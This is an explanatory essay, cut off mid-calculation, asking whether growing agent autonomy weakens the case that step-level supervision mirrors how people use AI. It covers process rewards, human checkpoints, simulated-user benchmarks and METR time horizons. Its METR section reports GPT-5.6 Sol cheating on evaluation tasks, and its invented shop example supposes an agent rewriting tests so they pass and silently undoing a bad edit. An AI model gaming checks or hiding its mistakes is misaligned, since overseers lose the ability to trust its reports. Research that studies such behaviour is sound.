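# Does growing agent autonomy undermine the argument that step-level supervision mirrors real AI use?

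## What step-level supervision is, and what counts as a step

Step-level supervision, also called process supervision, trains an AI system by giving it feedback on each intermediate step of its work. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether the answer was right or the program passed its tests. Researchers first compared the two on school mathematics and now apply both to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task. One argument for step-level supervision is that it resembles the way people use AI. They ask for something, look at the result, correct it and ask for the next thing. This argument looks weaker the longer an agent works unwatched. How much weaker depends on what counts as a step, and people use the word for things of very different sizes.

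### From a language model to an agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To turn one into an agent, developers put it inside a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version inside Codex, the coding agent of the company OpenAI. The program sends the user's request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, and hundreds of tool calls can come before that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has a definition in the same spirit: an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take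 actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. (Anthropic makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code.)

An action is a single tool call, command or file edit. An observation is what the action returns, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations on one task.

In an invented example, an online shop's monthly order lists leave out orders from the last day of the month. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent takes the first six actions below and reports that the bug is gone. The developer replies that the fix looks good but needs a test for February, so the agent takes two more actions and reports again. The developer then merges the change into the shop's code.

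| Action | What comes back | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the code for the month filter | The name of one file | +1 |
| 2. Read that file | Its contents | +1 |
| 3. Edit a date function that the invoices also use | The edit goes through | −1 |
| 4. Run the tests | Two invoice tests fail | +1 |
| 5. Undo the edit and correct the filter itself | The edit goes through | +1 |
| 6. Run the tests | All pass | +1 |
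| 7. Write a test for February | The new file | +1 |
| 8. Run the tests | All pass | +1 |

The last column is what a careful human grader might write down. An outcome grader would write one number for the whole table.

### One score or many

Those numbers matter because of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the behaviour in well-scored attempts more probable. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) treat the older training of chat models as a very limited case of this, in which the model sees one prompt, gives one response and receives one score, and the episode ends. An agent's episode runs over many time steps, so the reward can arrive on completion, along the way, or both.

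*Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) has the two rewards in their simplest form. Write s_t for the situation before action number t, a_t for the action itself, and T for the number of the last step. An outcome reward looks only at the final state:

R = r(s_T)

A process reward gives each step its own score, r_t = r(s_t, a_t), and the total is the sum:

R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

REINFORCE, one of the oldest of the training algorithms that Zhang and colleagues review, shows the difference this makes. It shifts the probability of each action the model took in proportion to R − b, where b is a baseline such as the average score. Suppose the agent fixes the order bug in half of its attempts, so b = 0.5. The attempt in the table succeeds, so R = 1 and all eight actions get the same weight of +0.5, including the bad edit in action 3. In a failed attempt, R = 0 and every action gets −0.5, including any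 sensible ones. Over enough attempts these errors should average out, since bad edits turn up more often in failures. With step scores, the algorithm can make action 3 less likely straight away. Working out which steps caused a success or failure is called credit assignment, and step labels provide part of the answer.

Real trajectories are about as mixed as the invented one. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent trajectories from four existing benchmarks. On BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, annotators judged 64.3% of the steps in failed trajectories to be correct. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, they judged 14.0% of the steps in successful trajectories to be wrong. A single score for the whole trajectory mislabels all of these steps.

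An agent can be trained with a score at the end of a task, scores during it, or both. *Agent-R1* (2025), a training framework, supports all of these because it stores each exchange with the environment as a separate record instead of joining them into one long string of text.

### Where the step scores come from

In the first work on step-level supervision, people marked the steps of mathematics solutions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used grade-school word problems, counted each line of a solution as a step, and asked annotators to find the first line with a major mistake. Without any reward model (a second model that learns to score the first one's work), training on final answers alone gave about as many wrong answers as training on worked solutions, 23.5% against 22.3%, but the reasoning was worse. Among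 solutions with the right answer, 19.8% contained a mistake, against 11.4%. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and about 800,000 labels, where Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000. They trained a reward model to score every step and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions. Its picks were right on 78.2% of a set of 500 problems, and it beat a reward model trained on outcomes regardless of the number of candidates. They did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the result is about grading solutions, although people sometimes cite it as a result about training the solver.

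Uesato and colleagues remarked in a footnote that the distinction applies to any sequence of actions, and researchers have since applied the method to agents. The labels had to change. A wrong line of algebra does no damage outside the page, but an agent can send an email or delete a file and be unable to undo it. Agents also have to explore, because they often don't know what their environment contains. Fan and colleagues therefore use three labels: +1 for a step that advances the task, −1 for one that is wrong or harmful, and 0 for a reasonable step that makes little progress, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If the agent in the shop example had kept its bad edit and rewritten the invoice tests to match, the rewriting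 would also have scored −1.

Labeling steps is slow, because two annotators with computer science degrees labeled each trajectory. They could consult official solutions and model-written annotations, and they agreed on 89.1% of steps. The three language models that wrote those annotations matched the final human labels only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so replacing the annotators with an off-the-shelf model would make the labels less reliable.

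A cheaper source of step scores is a process reward model, which learns from a limited number of human-labelled intermediate steps and can then score any number of new ones. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse data, the reward model takes in the trajectory so far plus the current step and returns a score for that step, r_t. Adding or averaging these scores gives a score for the whole trajectory. Lightman and colleagues instead multiplied the step probabilities to get the probability that every step is correct, so a solution with eight steps at 95% each scores about 66%.

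Developers can use such a model to choose among finished attempts, or they can train the agent on its scores. The name "process supervision" covers two ways of doing that training. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the objective is the sum of all the rewards in an episode, with later ones discounted somewhat, so an early action also earns credit for the good scores it makes possible later. Uesato and colleagues tried treating each step as its own episode, so nothing that happened later could change the reward for a line. Their model proposed 96 candidates for the next line, and the one with the highest score was kept before the process moved on to the line after.

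The third source of step labels, Monte Carlo estimation, doesn't require anyone to look at the steps. The agent finishes the job sixteen times from the state of the shop's code after action 2, and we count how often the tests pass at the end. We then do the same from the state after action 3. If the count drops from twelve to six, action 3 was probably a mistake. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that these labels measure a step's *value*, the chance of eventual success from that point, whereas human annotators judge its *correctness*. A step can be correct without improving the chance of success.

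The technique also takes a lot of compute for agents. Sixteen reruns after each of eight actions add up to 128 extra runs for one small bug, each starting from a restored copy of the code. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls the technique unreliable for agents and infeasible for long, complex tasks.

A Monte Carlo label is computed entirely from outcomes. Each step gets its own label, but no person has judged the step, so training on these labels resembles a person checking an agent's work only in that feedback comes at each step.

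### Four sizes of step

Uesato and Lightman both treated a line of reasoning as a step, but even that boundary is partly a matter of preference. Liu and colleagues list methods that score single tokens (the word fragments models produce one at a time) and others that merge neighbouring steps because the lines are too small to judge. Agents write lines of reasoning too. Before action 3, the model might have written that the date function cuts off the last day and needs changing. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) treats such reasoning and the action after it as separate outputs, while *Rewarding the Scientific Process* counts the reasoning, the action and the observation as one step.

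A developer who read that sentence in time could stop the agent before it acted. In practice, the developer may have little to read, because the data stream that Bolin describes for Codex carries a summary of the model's reasoning, with the rest encrypted.

The next larger unit is the action, and the bug fix has eight. At this level, a person can step in before anything happens. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, and a developer who knows that the invoices share that date function would have rejected action 3. Such an approval is one kind of human checkpoint, a point at which a person approves, corrects, redirects or reviews the agent's work. Users can also switch on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, and still interrupt it when they see something going wrong. Actions also vary in size. Zhang and colleagues allow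 a single action to contain a sequence of smaller ones, so a script that edits forty files may need one approval, the same as a command that lists a folder.

A turn is everything the agent does between a human message and the moment it stops. The bug fix has two turns, actions 1 to 6 and actions 7 to 8. Anthropic and Bolin both use the word in roughly this way, though for Anthropic a turn also ends if the agent asks a question or the user interrupts. The developer's checkpoint is the reply after the agent stops. In the example, the developer used it to make a useful request for a February test, but it came too late to catch the bad edit, which the agent had already undone and perhaps never mentioned. If the developer didn't approve or interrupt anything during actions 1 to 6, those actions were an unattended run, a stretch of work with no human checkpoint inside it.

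Much of the training literature uses "turn" for something smaller than a Codex user would. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a turn is one exchange between the agent and its environment. The agent gets an instruction, goes through some number of these exchanges with no further user input, and receives a single outcome reward at the end. "Multi-turn" training in this sense can be a long series of actions within a single Codex turn.

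The last unit is the whole task, from the first request to the merged change. A person can step in at the end by reading the code and accepting it, sending it back or throwing it away. The single score R usually applies to this unit. In a setup like that of *AgentGym-RL*, the whole task is one turn, since nobody replies to the agent. In real use, the task includes more than one turn as soon as the developer asks for another test. A score at the end of each turn is therefore outcome supervision within a single training episode of this kind, but step-level supervision within a developer's longer task.

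Whether people use AI step by step can depend on the size of the step. A developer who switches on auto-approve has stopped checking actions, but may still read and answer every report. Training that scores each action no longer looks much like what that developer does, though training that scores each turn still does. The agent work of Fan and colleagues, like *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, scores individual actions, which are the first thing auto-approve removes from the user's view.

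## The argument that step-level supervision mirrors how people use AI

The argument that step-level supervision is apt because people use models step by step (the mirroring argument, for short) turns up in pieces. One company writes about training on real use, another about users who interrupt half-finished work, and neither draws a conclusion about step scores. Put together, the pieces make this argument:

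1. People use models step by step.
2. Models serve people better when their training resembles the way people use them.
3. Step-level supervision resembles step-by-step use.
4. So step-level supervision is a suitable way to train models.

This is a reconstruction, and someone who holds the view might put it differently.

The claim about how people use AI is the easiest to check. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, draws on 11,260 recorded sessions and rebuilds 109 of them as tasks in which a simulated user clarifies goals, adds constraints and corrects mistakes. This shows that some people work this way, but it's poor evidence of how many do, because the benchmark keeps only about 1% of the sessions, chosen for clear goals and results that a program can check. Usage logs could refute the claim by showing that people mostly hand over a task and come back when it's finished.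 If logs showed that people give feedback between turns but not between the agent's individual actions, they would refute the claim for actions but not for turns.

Cursor, which makes a code editor and a series of models called Composer, tries to make training resemble use as closely as possible, which its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls a core tenet. The model trains with the same tools and surrounding software as in the product, on problems close to the ones users bring. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says the person who oversees the agent is the hardest thing to simulate, so Cursor also trains on the responses of real users. It turns those responses into rewards, updates the model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and users sent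 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

These gains are modest and reported by a company about its own product, and extra training of any kind might have produced some of them. A fairer test would also train a second copy of the model for the same extra amount, but with simulated users. If real people liked that copy just as well, there would be less reason to care whether training resembles use.

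Cursor's principle didn't initially lead it to score individual steps. For Composer 2, it applied the final reward to every token the model had produced, with some smaller rewards for things like coding style and penalties for poor tool calls. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes adding feedback at individual steps, but gives credit assignment as the reason. When an agent makes hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a list of the available tools at that point, sees how the model's probabilities change, and trains the model to produce the new probabilities without the reminder. This method would be just as useful for an agent that nobody watches.

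The principle that training should resemble use can even count against step scores. Jackson and colleagues note that most interactions are still short, so feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. They expect agents to move to longer tasks in the background and to return to the user every few hours or less. Feedback would be rarer but "crisper", because the user would judge a complete outcome instead of one edit. If use changes in this way, the training signal that resembles it is a score at the end of each long turn, and the mirroring argument would support outcome supervision within the turn.

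### The temporary version

Whether growing autonomy undermines the mirroring argument depends largely on why people work step by step. In the temporary version of the argument, they do so because models make mistakes. Most of this version appears in Cognition's *SWE-1*, a May 2025 announcement of three models for Windsurf, a code editor that Cognition now owns. The developers complained that the best coding models were trained mainly on whether the final code compiles and passes a test, while software engineers spend long stretches on unfinished work. They trained SWE-1 on incomplete states, long-running tasks and work spread across several places, such as the editor and the terminal.

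They also built two benchmarks. The Conversational SWE Task Benchmark starts partway through a session, with a task half done, and measures how well the agent handles the user's next request. The score runs from 0 to 10 and combines judges' ratings of helpfulness, efficiency and correctness with a measure of how accurately the agent edited the target files. The End-to-End SWE Task Benchmark starts from a new conversation and leaves the agent to solve the whole problem. Its score, also from 0 to 10, combines a judge's rating with the share of unit tests passed.

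The developers valued the mid-session test "as long as models are imperfect". They called independent work an increasingly important use of models because models were getting better at it, which implies that the end-to-end test would matter more over time. They said they were in an "intermediate period", in which a person steps in where the model goes wrong and the model continues from the corrected work. By their account, the reason for training this way weakens as models improve.

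Windsurf had a commercial interest in the idea that its editor's shared timeline makes good training material. The timeline was the editor's main attraction. It recorded what the user and the agent had each done, and the developers said it showed them which steps models could complete with and without help. The idea may still be right, but the announcement contains little evidence to test it. SWE-1 performed close to the best models of the time, but the developers didn't show how the same model would have done without the half-finished work. They called it "overfit" to the way their users behave and so weren't surprised that it did well with those users, which is roughly what one would expect if resemblance to real use matters.

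SWE-1's developers never mention step-level rewards. A model can train on half-finished work and still get a single score per attempt, so SWE-1 at best supports using realistic starting points.

### The permanent version

In the permanent version, people stay involved because some decisions are theirs to make, however good the agent is. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this view in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*. They deny that interaction is a workaround for immature models, and they criticize researchers for measuring agents almost entirely by what the agents can do alone. They propose measuring four dimensions instead, each with a formula. The last column of the table applies these dimensions to the invented shop bug, in which orders from the last day of the month are missing.

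| Dimension | What the formula measures | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | How similar the task the user has in mind is to the task as the agent interprets it | Whether the "last day" ends at midnight in the shop's time zone or the customer's |
| Steerability | After an intervention, how similar the agent's actions are to the ones the user wanted | Whether the agent leaves the invoices alone when the developer asks it to |
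| Verification | How often the user's judgement of the output agrees with the correct judgement | Whether the developer can tell from the report and the code that the bug is gone |
| Adaptability | Performance after a number of tasks, minus performance at the start | Whether the agent remembers the shared date function next month |

Steerability is the idea most directly relevant to step-level supervision. Wang and colleagues divide a trajectory into segments, each a run of actions with a control point, such as a choice between two approaches or a request for confirmation. The user makes decisions at the control points, and the agent chooses the low-level actions itself. In the shop example, a control point might come just before action 3, when the agent chooses which code to change. The user could let the search, the reading and the test runs pass without comment. So even people who think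 humans will always be involved don't necessarily want to check each action, and training that resembled the use they envision would score the agent at the control points.

Wang and colleagues answer three objections, including that AI will take over coding, so studying how people work with it would be needed only temporarily. They reply that people stay involved even if agents write nearly all the code. Larger tasks contain more decisions, many of which depend on personal taste, the organisation or something only one person knows. Human effort moves from writing code to specifying and evaluating it.

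This is a good defence of human involvement in general, but it concedes much of the case for involvement at individual steps. A developer can specify a task before the agent starts, do nothing while it runs, and evaluate the result after it stops. If all human effort moved to specification and evaluation, people would still be involved, but the first premise of the mirroring argument would be false for anything smaller than a turn.

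Another objection is that studies with people cost too much, take too long and are hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues suggest simulated users, automatic measures of code readability, and preference data from existing products. They admit that today's simulated users are too cooperative and too alike.

The remaining opponents of Wang and colleagues want researchers to build capable models and leave interaction to product designers. Wang and colleagues reply that training autonomous agents won't automatically produce good collaborators. They point to the improvement from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, when OpenAI put human preferences into the training objective. The example is good evidence for making training resemble use, but it doesn't bear on scoring steps because that kind of training scores whole responses.

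They also had two language models compare AI-written solutions with human-written ones on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. All the AI-written solutions had passed the benchmark's tests, but in 57% of cases both models found a difference in what the code does. These differences were more common in solutions from newer coding models. If an issue leaves that much open, someone has to decide what the code should do, and better coding ability doesn't settle that. However, a difference from the human-written solution isn't necessarily a fault, and the language models may have misjudged some of the comparisons.

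Wang and colleagues write in an appendix that they don't know whether full autonomy is the end state. They think people are necessary for accountability, for judgement in new situations and for settling what the user meant.

Growing autonomy directly threatens the temporary version, since nobody needs to correct an agent on a task it can reliably finish. In *SWE-Together*, stronger agents generally succeeded more often with fewer corrections from the simulated user, as the temporary version predicts. Autonomy threatens the permanent version only if people stop wanting control. Some may never have wanted much. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a user study of a tool for following what coding agents do, found that some participants cared mainly about the final outcome, while others kept inspecting the steps to feel in control. Other people seem to want control for its own sake. *How developers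 split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey, found that about a third of the developers who used agents preferred collaborating to delegating even on a simple, low-stakes task.

The number of interventions alone can't show which of the two versions is right. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a study of agents that choose when to involve a human partner, points out that an agent may call on a person equally often whether it can't do the work or the person is better placed to do it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the agent can do alone and how much the person adds. In the study's navigation task, agents that did better alone tended to involve the human selectively, when the human had the shorter route. A fall in interventions as models improve would fit the temporary version, while interventions that persist where the user knows something the agent doesn't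 would fit the permanent one.

### A score is not an interruption

Even if people keep working step by step and training should resemble how they work, it doesn't follow that models should train on step scores, because scoring a step is different from intervening at it.

Say the developer in the shop example interrupts after action 2 and writes that the agent should leave the date function alone because the invoices use it too. The agent then has to drop its plan, make a new one and still follow the instruction several actions later. A grader who gives action 3 a −1 has noticed the same problem, but that score only changes the model's weights after the attempt. Nobody wrote to the agent during the attempt, so the model got no practice at being interrupted.

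The term "process supervision" has helped to blur the difference between training and use. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) applies it to both training and deployment methods that rely on intermediate steps people can understand. A user who checks an agent's steps is then doing process supervision, so training resembles use by definition. The formal definition in *The Critical Horizon* (2026) is much narrower. A learner receives trajectories from a fixed policy, with each step labeled 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. The labels can't affect the trajectories they describe.

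Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCLI*, have a notation that makes the difference easy to see. *RealCLI* is a benchmark of 101 command-line tasks, and an agent does each task once alone and once with a scripted user who reveals requirements gradually, corrects the agent and decides whether to authorise risky actions. Write A_E for the agent's actions in its environment and O_E for what the environment returns. Write A_C for the agent's messages to the user and O_U for the user's messages to the agent. Then the agent has:

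Alone: actions A_E, observations O_E

With a user: actions A_E ∪ A_C, observations O_E ∪ O_U

Step-level supervision scores each action but does not change these sets. An agent that trains alone never sees anything from O_U, even if every action is scored. An agent can also train with a user who interrupts it ten times and get only one score, at the end. Trainers can choose separately how many scores to give and whether to include a person in the trajectory, but the mirroring argument treats these as one choice.

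Some step labelling resembles real use more closely. In *ToolComp* (2025), annotators who marked a step as incorrect had to rewrite it, and the model continued from the rewritten step. The resulting trajectories contain a kind of human intervention, but the model didn't have to respond to an objection or ask what the annotator wanted, because the annotator had already fixed the step.

A defender of the mirroring argument could reply that an intervention just puts the agent in a new situation, and that step scores teach a model to choose a good action in whatever situation it is in. Such a model should cope with a file that the user has just changed. This is plausible as long as the goal stays the same, but users also change goals, and a grader normally scores every step of a trajectory against one goal. If the user withdraws a requirement halfway through, the agent may need to undo a step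 that deserved +1 when it was taken.

Benchmarks with simulated users suggest that skill at working alone carries over only partly to working with a user. In *RealCLI*, models updated their plan after hitting an obstacle in 80.2% of the relevant scenarios, but recognised that the task itself had grown only 51.7% of the time. They did well at following a series of changed requirements (98.8%) but much worse at keeping to earlier constraints (54.4%) or handling instructions that conflicted across turns (29.3%). In 53.3% of the cases where the result broke a constraint and the benchmark also checked communication, the agent had passed every communication check, meaning it responded properly to the instruction but delivered work that violated it.

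Having a user made almost no difference to the average result. Across eleven models running in Claude Code, agents passed 46.8% of tasks with the user and 47.4% alone. Adding the user did change individual results, with 17.9% of runs going from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure. Of the successful runs with a user, 91.0% failed at least one check on collaboration. That failure rate is probably less bad than it sounds, because Liu, Wang and their coauthors wrote the scenarios to expose agents' failures, and an agent fails a scenario if it misses any item on the checklist.

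Users also intervene by editing the code themselves instead of sending a message. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found user changes to the code in 59.0% of the sessions in one public dataset. To test how agents handle such changes, it gave nine models 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When the agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user edited it in a way that conflicted with the task and sent a message about the edit. Success rates fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, and 63.3% of failed runs still contained the conflicting code at the end. Without the edits, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max solved about the same share of tasks (76.5% and 75.2%), but the edits lowered MiniMax's success rate by 13.8 points and Qwen's by only 4.8. This was a stress test with deliberately wrong edits, and real users presumably do less damage to their own projects.

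Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, similarly interrupted six models from 2025 about 60% of the way through web tasks. After the user added a requirement, the best model finished around 55% of tasks and the weakest around 23%. They compared these results with those of agents that never got the new information, so it's hard to say how many of the failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the tasks.

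But in *SWE-Touch*, the two models that did best alone, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, lost only 1.8 and 1.3 points. Perhaps a sufficiently capable model handles interruptions without much special practice. Tan and colleagues don't show how either model was trained, so both may already have had plenty of practice. But if the pattern held for models that had only ever trained alone, it would count against the premise that training has to resemble use.

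None of these benchmarks compares step-level supervision with outcome supervision, so they can't show that step scores make models worse at working with people, or no better. An experiment could test the resemblance by training two copies of a model on the same tasks without a user, one on step scores and one on final results, until they do equally well alone. Both would then work with a simulated developer like the one in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), who starts with an incomplete request, reviews the agent's plan, inspects its files and reveals further requirements as the work goes on. If the copy trained on step scores handled that user no better than the other, the important part of the third premise would fail, because step-level supervision would resemble step-by-step use without preparing a model for it.

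## What autonomy benchmarks measure

The temporary version of the mirroring argument holds that people work step by step because models make mistakes. If so, they should need fewer checkpoints as agents learn to finish longer tasks. The best-known measurements of the length of tasks agents can finish come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives each model a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Between 2023 and 2026, the 50% horizon of the best models rose from about four minutes to at least sixteen hours. A sixteen-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human sixteen hours, not that people can leave it alone for two working days.

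### From human times to a curve

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. It gives them roughly the same instructions and tools that the agents will get, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

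A model then attempts each task six times inside an agent loop like the one in Codex, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check runs that look like cheating and rescore them where necessary. This gives METR about a thousand passes and fails, each for a task whose human completion time is known or estimated.

Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% to near 0%. Write t for a task's human time, h for the model's 50% horizon and β for the steepness of the curve. The predicted success rate p is then:

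p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half. The curve works with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of task length counts as the same increase in difficulty. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) gives the equation solved for time, which yields a horizon for any success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% the term in the first bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is shorter than h. How much shorter depends on β.

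METR's assumption that each doubling of human task time adds the same difficulty for models doesn't quite hold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises about as METR assumes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

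### Longer horizons, wider intervals

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the figures below, which come from METR's chart as it stood in April. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Time Horizon 1.1, the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
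|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures near the bottom are much less certain than those near the top. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has actual human times for just five of those. METR (2026) already called the expanded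 set nearly saturated in a progress report for February. METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The fitting method also matters more at this end. On 3 March METR removed a penalty on the curve's parameters that it had included in its regression by mistake. METR reports that this cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. A likely reason is that the penalty flattened the curve, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, so the corrected figure could be as low as 4 hours 16 minutes.

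The speed of growth depends on the starting date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper introducing the method, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with o3's at around 110 minutes. Time Horizon 1.1 gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series but 89 days for models since 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives about four months. It attributes that figure to the original plot, but the original paper found about seven months. Over a year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by nearly 4, four months by 8, and 89 days by 17. Lee thinks the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may be a statistical artifact.

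The evidence for steady growth is stronger than the evidence for any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which remains an open question.

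METR (2026) got three time horizons from one set of runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent loop. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes gives more than 270 hours. Dropping them gives 71 hours, but the interval is 13 to 11,400 hours because the dropped runs include most of the evidence on several long tasks. R&D World quotes METR as saying it considers none of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos.

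The spread between 11 and 270 hours shows why it matters how people check an agent's work. If the agent in the shop example had made the tests pass by rewriting the invoice tests, a developer who checked only whether they passed would count that as a success, but one who read the changes would not. The apparent horizon of a model like Sol depends on which check is used, and training that rewards only passing tests has the same problem.

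### Human time without a human

According to METR's tracker, a horizon measures how difficult a task is, in units of human time, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent that works four times as fast would finish a sixteen-hour task in four hours. In a January note, METR (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of *serial* human labour, meaning work that one person has to do in order. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR's typical long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem. An agent that runs overnight may only have done a long list of small jobs, and usage logs are where to find how long agents actually run.

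Nobody talks to the agent during a METR run. The agent receives complete instructions and works until it finishes or runs out of time or tokens. A long time horizon can therefore show that a user *could* delegate a task, but not that anyone does. Developers may supervise an agent more or less than it needs, for example by approving every command or by turning on auto-approve.

Horizons also can't confirm or refute the permanent version of the argument, because METR's tasks have no user and the task designers have already made the decisions a user would otherwise make. For the shop bug, they would have specified whether the month ends at midnight in the shop's time zone or the customer's, so an agent that never asked would do just as well.

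METR's own paper lists other ways its tasks differ from real work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. No task includes other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. A user might want to approve an action because it could delete something important, and a benchmark with few such actions is a poor guide to how often users want to approve actions for that reason.

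The human times are also longer than someone who knows the job would need. METR compares its testers to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A developer who has worked on the shop's code for years might fix the date bug in twenty minutes, while a contractor who first has to learn how the invoices work would need two hours. METR would call that a two-hour task, but handing it to an agent saves the developer only twenty minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the estimated gap between a generally skilled programmer and a specialist at up to tenfold.

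Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and company work is even larger, with 80% success at Google on tasks of only about nine minutes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. The companies' tasks, models and ways of estimating time differ from METR's, so these results don't refute METR's horizons, but they make it risky to treat a horizon as the length of an ordinary work assignment that a user can safely hand over.

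METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task requires judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Growth on tasks that a program can check may therefore be a poor guide to performance on tasks where a person has to judge the result.

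Successive models attempted largely the same benchmark tasks, and later models finished much longer ones without help. The need for correction during a task has therefore fallen, at least for well-specified software work. Witkin concludes that it is hard to say what substantive thing the benchmark measures, but that goes too far for the question of autonomy.

### The reliability a user needs

A 50% success rate is a low bar for work that nobody checks. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's graph doesn't address reliability and that there is no data at 95% or 99% success. METR doesn't report a time horizon at 99% because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and it is hard to measure how long those take humans. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, since a model can't reach 99% if 2% of the tasks are impossible.

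The logistic curve does at least allow a rough calculation. Take 16 hours (960 minutes) as Mythos Preview's 50% horizon and 3 hours 6 minutes (186 minutes) as its 80% horizon. These two points determine the steepness:

186 / 960 = (1/4)^(1/β), so 1/β ≈ 1.18 and β ≈ 0.84

For 99%, the term 1/p − 1 is 1/99:

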